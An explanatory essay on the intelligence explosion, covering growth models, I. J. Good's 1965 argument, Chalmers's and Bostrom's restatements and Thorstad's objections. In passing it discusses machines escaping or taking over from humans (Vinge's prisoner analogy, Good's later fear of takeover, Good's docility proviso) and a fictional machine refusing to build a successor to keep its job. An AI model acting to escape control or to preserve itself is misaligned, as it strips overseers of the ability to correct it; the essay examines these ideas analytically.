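# The intelligence explosion and the gap between human and superhuman minds

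## What the idea of an intelligence explosion says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems themselves. The idea is that AI systems do part of AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems then do more of the research or do it better. The statistician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965. Many researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, a loose term that covers everything from runaway progress to a small gain that soon fades.

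Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in how fast progress must become. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a dramatic speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. (AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reserves it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. The first sense is more common, and it doesn't require infinite capabilities.

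### Training, running and compute

Most current AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training a model means finding good values for those numbers. Computers feed the network text, images or practice problems, score its output or compare it with a target, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. They repeat this many times, and the developer keeps the final numbers. Running the model, also called inference, means calculating its output for a new input. The finished network is a file, so a developer can run as many copies at once as the hardware allows.

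Both activities use compute, the field's word for computing hardware and the calculations it performs. Research uses compute too, because testing a new training method requires training a model with it.

Hardware progress means better chips and more of them. Software progress means better algorithms, data, code and training methods, which let the same chips achieve more. Software progress is often measured by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

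*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives rough yearly growth rates for three factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and algorithmic efficiency has about tripled each year. The product is a little over elevenfold. The researchers round this down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", as if the amount of hardware had grown tenfold, and warn that every factor is uncertain. Human researchers did most of the work behind these rates, so growth would have to be well above them to count as an intelligence explosion.

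Software and hardware differ most in how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. A developer can use a better model to help develop the next one almost at once, but better hardware has to be manufactured first. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that adjusting an existing model takes far less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but they estimate that making as many new chips as the world already has would take about a year. New chip factories take years to build.

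For this reason, much of the recent literature focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code produce all the gains while the amount of hardware stays roughly fixed. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a software feedback loop too weak to accelerate on its own might accelerate once AI also designs the chips, or once robots also build the factories, though they expect such an explosion to begin less suddenly.

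### Why a loop need not accelerate

Suppose that some measure of AI progress stands at 100, and compare three ways in which it might grow.

| Month | Linear: 10 points a month | Exponential: 10% a month | Super-exponential: 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 |
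| 6 | 160 | 177 | 577 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each month, so its percentage rate falls, here from 10% to under 7%. Economists who model the loop describe any such fall as fizzling out, even though the total keeps rising. Exponential growth keeps its percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time, here a little over seven months. In the super-exponential column the rate climbs, so the first doubling takes almost three and a half months and the next less than two. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same sequence of rates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and shows that the total would still be finite at every date if the pattern went on for ever. A rising growth rate alone therefore doesn't mean that the total will become infinite at some date. After one month nobody could tell the columns apart, and real measurements of AI progress are a good deal noisier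 than this table.

The existence of a feedback loop does not determine which column it follows. Cunningham and colleagues remark that arguably most technologies involve feedback of some kind. Engineers, for instance, have used computers to design better computer chips for decades. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

A simple case shows how the race can go either way. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that they need one year to double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware can now run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling requires exactly twice as much work, it takes another year, and growth is exponential. If it requires only one and a half times as much, it takes nine months, and as long as that ratio holds each later doubling comes sooner. If it requires three times as much, it takes eighteen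 months, and progress slows. Humans have dropped out of the loop in every one of these cases, yet only one of them accelerates. (The sums also assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, which is generous, since researchers duplicate one another's efforts.)

A jump in speed is different from a continuing acceleration. When AI systems first take over a body of research from humans, progress speeds up because the new workforce is larger and faster. Davidson and colleagues expect this initial speed-up, but add that progress may slow again afterwards if the loop is weak. They still allow that a big enough jump could count as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger condition, in which AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training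 compute. Full automation does not guarantee this, though they note that some writers have assumed it does.

### Four separate claims

Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion may be asserting any or all of the following:

1. Machines improve machines.
2. The improvement accelerates.
3. It ends far above human level.
4. Being far above human level gives decisive power.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Machines already improve machines modestly. Ord cites AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly, and others that help write the code for their successors. The example of the doublings shows why this does not amount to acceleration.

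Acceleration might stop early. Ord lists several ceilings that the process could hit well before the limits of intelligence, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks as a type of algorithm, of the available training data, and of whatever system started the process. The process may also accelerate something other than intelligence. Many recent models track the efficiency of AI software, so growth in them means more AI workers of the same ability running on the same hardware. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI workers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI systems improve quickly at the narrow tasks of AI research without a matching gain in other work. One reason this might happen is that a system learning to code can test its attempts and see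 within moments whether they succeed, whereas feedback in biology, as Chan and colleagues note, may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

Even if AI ends up far above human level, decisive power does not automatically follow. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators may insist on their procedures. Rivals may also acquire similar systems before the leader can exploit its advantage. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would plateau near human intelligence, but they stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". A more skilled player can still lose from a weak enough position, as a chess master who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player. The opposing argument is that modern checks on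 power, between states or between branches of government, work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. Chan and colleagues consider the danger of these checks failing grave enough to call for urgent preparation.

Superintelligence does not depend on acceleration either, so an argument against acceleration is not by itself an argument against superintelligence. AI might pass far beyond human level at a steady pace, and Genewein and colleagues name three routes besides recursive improvement: larger versions of existing systems, new technical paradigms, and large collectives of AI agents.

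*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) summarizes the two sides of the debate in two sentences. It cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early theorists of the subject, for the view that recursive self-improvement could lead to an explosion. It cites the AI researcher François Chollet for the view that basic constraints or diminishing returns prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human comprehension and control. Chollet could be right about that even if machines go on improving machines indefinitely, a point that is easy to miss in summaries like this one.

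### Three ways of exceeding a human

"Far above human level" is ambiguous too. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes minds that think faster than ours, collectives that outdo us through numbers and organisation, and minds that think better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, compares these to a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

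In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) illustrates the advantage of speed alone by asking the reader to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. One day for the captors would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" because the prisoner's mind is otherwise an ordinary human one.

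A developer can add AI workers almost for free by copying a trained model, along with everything it has learned. Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce this might yield. OpenAI has enough hardware for running models to generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. The team says this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and it depends on AI systems with expert ability costing no more to run than today's models.

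Speeding up a worker and adding more workers have different effects. A person working ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra workers help most when they can divide a job into parts and do them in parallel.

A mind of higher quality, in Bostrom's sense, can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no faster at the tasks humans can do. The difference is usually compared to the one between humans and other animals. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. The intuition is that neither more time nor more dogs would be enough. Vinge has no experiment to support this, but the example illustrates how quality differs from quantity. Humans with enough time or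 enough colleagues could match a rival that was only faster or more numerous, because they could take every step in its thinking themselves.

Speed and numbers still matter. A million expert researchers who never sleep could transform a science even if none of them had a thought beyond human reach. Genewein and colleagues judge superintelligence by results. The system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A large enough crowd of fast, human-grade minds might conceivably meet that standard. Bostrom also suggests that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a large workforce of ordinary ability might design a better kind of mind. Whether it would is uncertain, since, as Chan and colleagues note, even a vast number of mediocre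 researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

Scales that run from a flea or a chimpanzee to Einstein compare only the quality of thinking, so the number of AI workers and their speed do not bear on them directly. Quality is also harder to quantify than speed or the number of copies. Running ten times as fast or having ten times as many copies has a clear meaning, but it is not obvious what it would mean to think ten times better.

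## I. J. Good's argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) made three of the four claims in a single paragraph: that machines will improve machines, that this will lead to runaway improvement, and that it will leave human intelligence far behind. Most later writing on the intelligence explosion starts from that paragraph.

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who spent much of the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. He was chief statistician there to Alan Turing, the mathematician who had set out the basic principles of computation before the war, and he helped build and program one of the first electronic computers. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, that the two men played chess and talked about intelligent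 machines. Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and stayed in Virginia for the rest of his life.

### A paper about memory and meaning

The intelligence explosion takes up very little of the 1965 paper. Good devotes about four of its fifty-odd pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the rest to a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. He thought engineers would need such a theory to build an ultraintelligent machine.

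The theory extends the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that the brain represents a thought by a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stays active as a unit for perhaps half a second and suppresses its rivals. Good added that when an assembly breaks up, smaller groups of its neurons, called "subassemblies", remain active for a while, typically about ten seconds, and help to determine which assembly comes next. His example is a person reciting several hundred digits of pi. The digit 5 occurs in many places and is followed by different digits, so the reciter can't work out the next digit from the current one alone. The reciter can work it out from the fading subassemblies left by the last six digits, provided that no run of six occurs twice.

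On this account, the meaning of a statement is roughly the set of subassemblies that it leaves behind. Good argued that storing meanings saves a lot of space. If people could word every proposition in a hundred ways, a memory that stored wordings would need 10,000 links to associate two propositions, while a memory that stored meanings would need one. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine should store meanings too, but he didn't think its designers had to solve every problem about meaning first. An artificial neural network might learn meanings from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

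None of this is relevant to whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Good allowed that the first ultraintelligent machine might not use a neural network, and hoped that his theory would then still be useful to psychologists.

### Survival, value and the forecast

Good's first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He offers little support for it. He writes that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems made by "microbes and men" and those it created itself. Barrat connects the sentence to the Cold War and Good's wartime experience of computers helping to defeat a mortal threat. This reading is plausible, though Good doesn't make the connection explicit.

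The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggested, with some humour, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. He guessed that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", which is 100 million pounds. On these figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to justify spending a millikeynes. But Good also noted that the machine's value could be negative, since humans might become redundant. If it could be minus a megakeynes, the same calculation could count as strongly against the project as for it.

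Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978. No one had built one by the end of the century.

His expectations about design have held up better. He predicted a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel, able to handle ordinary language with ease and connected to a conventional computer and a store of information. Today's leading systems do use large neural networks, which run on chips that perform many calculations at once. They do not link the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which Good had suggested. He also qualified his expectation of parallelism, noting that reliable electronic parts might need fewer operations than unreliable neurons do. His success in predicting the design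 is not evidence for his predictions about what the machine would do once built.

### The argument in steps

The famous paragraph contains a definition, a premise and a chain of conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
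4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. People would therefore need to invent nothing after the first such machine, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

The definition can't be false, and few people would dispute the premise. The problem is the step from the third line to the fourth, where Good moves from "could" to "would". He calls the explosion unquestionable, but he needs at least four more assumptions to reach that conclusion.

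Good's argument requires that better designs exist. In 1962 he considered a ceiling on machine intelligence, below which machines would be very useful but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it. In a note he also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He preferred more ordinary explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as the size of head that a body can carry. These guesses are reasonable, but they are too uncertain to support a conclusion that is supposed to be unquestionable.

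The step must also repeat, so the second machine must be able to design a better third machine, and so on. This is plausible if "better" means more intelligent, because a more intelligent machine should also be a better designer, but less plausible if the first machine's best design is a cheaper copy of itself. Each machine must also be willing to design its successor. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

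An intelligence explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too fast. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, that its successor gains 20 points, and that each later gain is half the one before. Every machine would design a better one, but none would ever reach 140.

Finally, the steps have to come quickly. If each new machine took thirty years to design and build, the series might go a long way, but it would not be an explosion. In the 1962 chapter, Good had explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed. He expected giant strides every month in fields such as medicine, but gave no calculation. An editor of the book objected at the end of the chapter that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. The editor chose a poor example, psychical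 research, but the objection is serious if designing better minds is such a problem.

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with several of these assumptions written out.

The proviso about docility belongs only to the fifth line. A machine that nobody controlled could also set off an explosion, but people would have no reason to welcome it. Barrat observes that writers who quote the paragraph frequently leave the proviso out. The proviso is odder than it looks, because Good expects the machine to tell people how to control it. They would have to rely on its advice just when they were least able to check it. The proviso also covers only the first machine, although Good expected much more capable ones to follow soon. Good (1959) had come closer to the difficulty in an earlier version of the argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that the outcome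 might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

### Where the first machine comes from

Part of Good's conclusion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, is true by definition, because an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human before it has designed anything. The argument starts by assuming such a machine, so it gives no reason to think that people can build one. If people can only ever build machines about as clever as themselves, all five lines of the argument may be true without an intelligence explosion ever happening.

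Good's reasons for thinking that people could build an ultraintelligent machine are separate from his argument and much weaker. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that it was pointless to build a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also held that most of the difficulty would be in reaching the intelligence of an ape, because he found what a baby learns before it can speak more remarkable than anything that comes later. In 1962 he had placed the hard part even lower, at the intelligence of a small lizard. He thought then that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard, and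 one equal to a baby Newton only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby.

The evidence for this comes mostly from evolution. Good noted that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, and inferred that the last stretch must have been comparatively easy. But how long a step took evolution may not indicate how long it will take engineers. And even if the stretch from lizard to human is short, we cannot infer the length of the stretch from human to far above human, because evolution has not covered it.

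The 1959 version avoids the problem by requiring less of the machine. In it, Good wrote only that once a machine is "good enough", people can put it to work on designing a better one. That machine needn't surpass people at anything except machine design, and even there it needn't surpass them by far. But "good enough" leaves the main question open, because Good doesn't say how good a machine would have to be before its improvements led to further ones.

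### One person and the people who built the machine

Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", that is, with individual people. This matters for the third line, where the inference works rather well if a lone inventor built the first ultraintelligent machine. By definition the machine surpasses its inventor at designing machines, so it could presumably improve on the inventor's best design, which is the machine itself.

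Good expected an enormously expensive project rather than a lone inventor, and wrote that nobody would start on a blueprint until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". A machine can be better than each of those people without being better than all of them together, just as the strongest person in a crowd may be unable to lift what ten of the others can lift together.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers needed ten years to build the first machine, and that the next improvement requires the same 10,000 researcher-years of work. A machine that does the work of fifty excellent researchers far surpasses any one of them, but it would need 200 years to make the improvement alone. Working with the original thousand, it would shorten the job from ten years to about nine and a half. The machine would help build a better one, as Good said it could, but progress would be only 5% faster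 than before.

Good could reply in several ways. The machine would not have to rediscover what the community knows, because its builders could teach it its own construction, as he put it in 1962. It might also have ideas that no number of human researchers would have, so counting researcher-years would understate its abilities. And there could be many machines. With a hundred, the same calculation gives about twenty months instead of ten years. Good had noticed in 1962 that machines could exchange information much faster than "human committees", which have to talk, and that with close enough communication it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He didn't use the point in 1965, and the machine he imagined was so expensive that a hundred would have been hard to pay for, but copies of today's trained models cost almost nothing to make.

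The objection shows that "smarter than any human" is the wrong threshold for an explosion, because machines would have to exceed the output of the research community. The gap between these two thresholds is even wider if human achievement depends more on accumulated collective knowledge than on individual brainpower. But the objection doesn't refute the idea that machines could improve machines, since a single clever engineer can often improve something that a thousand people made.

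Some later writers define the endpoint less ambiguously. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe an intelligence explosion as ending in systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". But they start it from human-level AI, so they still have to explain how a machine that matches one person comes to outperform a whole profession.

### Turing, von Neumann and Vinge

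Turing predicted before Good did that machines would overtake people. In 1951 he presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his prediction that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In another broadcast, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people should feel greatly humbled even so. He doesn't suggest in these remarks that machines will overtake humans by designing better machines. Good's own references for the explosion go back to a book review he published in 1951.

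A remark by John von Neumann is another supposed forerunner of Good's argument, but a weaker one. In his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, fellow mathematician Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that von Neumann saw it approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam was paraphrasing a private conversation, and his account was published after von Neumann had died. Vinge cited it in 1993 as an early use of the word "singularity", but pointed out that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, not minds greater than human.

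Vinge did much to make Good's paragraph a standard part of this history. He quoted it in full, including its proviso and the forecast for the twentieth century, and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The criticism is a little hard on Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1959 and human redundancy in 1965, though he passed over both quickly.

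Vinge also stated the assumption about speed that Good had left out. He saw no reason why more intelligent entities should not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He noted that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and argued by analogy that faster minds would bring a similar jump in speed. The analogy makes a large jump easier to imagine, but it is no reason to expect each jump to come sooner than the last. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

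### Good's later doubts

Good seems to have changed his mind about his paper's opening sentence, written during the Cold War, which said that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. In it, as Barrat quotes it, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

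The evidence for this is one unpublished document, a biography that nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and longtime friend. Barrat was writing a book that warns against superintelligence, so the document supported his case. But he prints the passage in Good's own words, and before Pendleton looked for the paper, she had already told him that Good had changed his mind. The passage is probably genuine, but it is only a few lines in a playful biography, and it uses the cautious word "suspects" and doesn't develop the position.

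Good did not withdraw the argument. Machines could take over only after becoming far more capable than people, so he seems to have believed in the explosion as firmly in later life as he had earlier. But he gave up hope that it would turn out well, citing rivalry between countries. In 1962 he had expected the machines to resolve that rivalry themselves. If America and Russia each built one, he thought, the two machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to join into a single machine.

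## How Chalmers and Bostrom restated the argument, and Thorstad's objections

Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable but left most of his assumptions unstated. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers rewrote the argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) analyzed the same question using the ratio of the effort put into improving AI to the difficulty of improving it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives good reason to expect the growth they describe.

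### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, each of which Chalmers qualifies with the words "absent defeaters":

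1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps, but preferred a cautious claim that was still interesting. He gave human-level AI a somewhat better than even chance of arriving before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

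A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage, or a decision by people or machines not to build a successor could do this. The definition has to be this narrow because if it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought lack of motivation was the most likely defeater, though he doubted that a ban would last forever. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

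The opening premise addresses a gap in Good's paragraph, which gave no reason to think that people could build the first machine. Chalmers gives two reasons. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role after Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised a problem with it. Intelligence might have evolved only through extraordinary luck, and any creature that wonders about this would still be on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

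The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be either, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent. But people who produced AI by machine learning could probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This step is the easiest part of the argument to accept, because it only requires going from the intelligence of an average human to slightly beyond that of the most intelligent one.

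### The proportionality thesis

Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes many more steps. AI₁ is the first machine above human level, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every machine can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, intelligence keeps increasing along the series and must eventually reach superintelligence. Chalmers bases this premise on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

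If each machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself, ability multiplies by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, after fifty generations. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds about 1.21, so ability levels off about 21% above its starting point, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said.

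There are many possibilities between these two:

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Ability after 50 generations | Ability the series can never exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (10%, 10%, 10%, …) | 117 times the start | No limit |
| 99% as large (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, …) | 45 times | About 17,000 times |
| 95% as large (10%, 9.5%, 9.0%, …) | 6 times | 7 times |
| Half as large (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

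The thesis therefore doesn't have to be exactly true, but small errors compound. Chalmers suggests, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence might mean 100 times human intelligence. If intelligence grew by 10% each generation, it would pass that mark in the 49th, but if the 10% gain shrank by a twentieth each time, it would never get near it. He also notes that the thesis needs to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

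The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If δ is a fixed 10 points, a series that starts at 100 reaches only 600 after fifty generations and takes 990 to reach 10,000. Chalmers first defines δ as a difference, then suggests treating it as a ratio to avoid this problem. He concedes that for any scale on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He responds by allowing only scales that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence, but people could disagree widely about which scales those are.

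Another version of the argument does not use the word "intelligence". It requires some ability, such as programming, that lets a system create others with proportionately more of the same ability, and it requires other abilities to increase along with that one. An explosion in programming skill would matter much less if it did not also improve abilities in science or warfare. Chalmers expects enough of these correlations to make an explosion interesting, but he treats their strength as an open question.

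Chalmers's direct defence of proportionality is very short. He thinks that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he suggests that Turing designed a computer, while an average human designed nothing of importance, even though the difference in their design abilities was relatively small.

After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. AI design may be different. But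 because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, any reason to believe in an intelligence explosion has to come from evidence about AI design, not from the form alone.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one cheaper

The proportionality thesis covers what each machine can create, but not how much work that takes. If the first 10% gain took a year and each later one took twice as long as the last, the tenth would take 512 years. Chalmers fills this gap by adding the premise that machines above human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. In his most favourable case, each machine spends two years of its own subjective time building a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. To an outside observer, the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. He notes that the laws of physics would stop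 the series well before that.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) includes the work needed for each improvement in its definition of recursive self-improvement. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says that a system shows "positive recursive gain" when it helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. He counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if this happens in generation after generation. It isn't enough for a successor to reach an old level of performance with fewer resources, because the definition concerns the resources it needs to surpass itself by a similar margin.

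A series of machines that each make a 10% improvement for exactly the same work satisfies the proportionality thesis but fails Sunehag's test. Ability still grows by a factor of 117 in fifty generations, so failing the test doesn't rule out superintelligence.

The test comes closest to measuring acceleration in the simple case where the hardware is fixed and machines do all the work, because a doubling that takes less work then also comes sooner. In the earlier example, AI researchers double the efficiency of the software they run on, so each hour of their research uses half as much computing. If the next doubling requires one and a half times as much research, it needs only three-quarters as much computing as the last one and comes sooner on the same chips.

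In real AI development, improvements can arrive faster even as they require more machine work, because people still do some of the work and the supply of computing grows. Sunehag counts human and machine work separately and notes that a project takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Imagine a laboratory that can supply 100 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of machine work a day. An improvement that requires 3,000 human hours and 100,000 machine hours takes at least 30 days, because the human work takes that long. If the next one requires 1,000 human hours and 200,000 machine hours, it can be finished in 20 days, even though the machine work has doubled. But if the machine work doubles again, the third improvement takes at least 40 days, however little human work it requires. Someone who saw only how long the first two took might conclude that the laboratory's AI was getting better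 at improving AI.

Sunehag applies the test to a worked example, not to a real line of AI models. The example is a program that searches an unordered catalogue for words and keeps the groups into which it has sorted the entries, so that later searches take less work. It passes the test for a chosen finite number of rounds. If the size of the improvement stays fixed and the work comes in whole steps, any such series must end, because a job of 1,000 steps can be shortened at most 999 times. The series can continue beyond that only if the improvements become larger or the system receives more information.

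### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom puts effort and difficulty into one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that people and machines apply to improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

With these definitions the equation can't be wrong, because anyone can calculate a recalcitrance afterward that fits whatever happened. If AI progress stalls while effort rises, for example, recalcitrance must have risen. Predicting anything with the equation requires independent evidence about how effort and recalcitrance change as AI improves, and this requires a unit of intelligence, which nobody has agreed on.

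It still helps show what different assumptions imply. Suppose the system does the design work and doubling its intelligence doubles its optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, growth is linear. The percentage rate of growth rises only if recalcitrance falls.

Bostrom's best-known model assumes that recalcitrance does fall, in inverse proportion to intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These numbers follow from the equation dI/dt = k(1 + I)I, where I is the system's intelligence, starting at 1. The 1 in the brackets is a constant outside effort, the I beside it is the system's own effort, and the I after the brackets comes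 from the falling recalcitrance. The constant k is set so that outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Nearly everything remarkable about the result comes from the assumption about recalcitrance, because with constant recalcitrance the same two sources of effort would produce only exponential growth.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving systems will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of an average human. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and that most writers on the subject have faster growth in mind.

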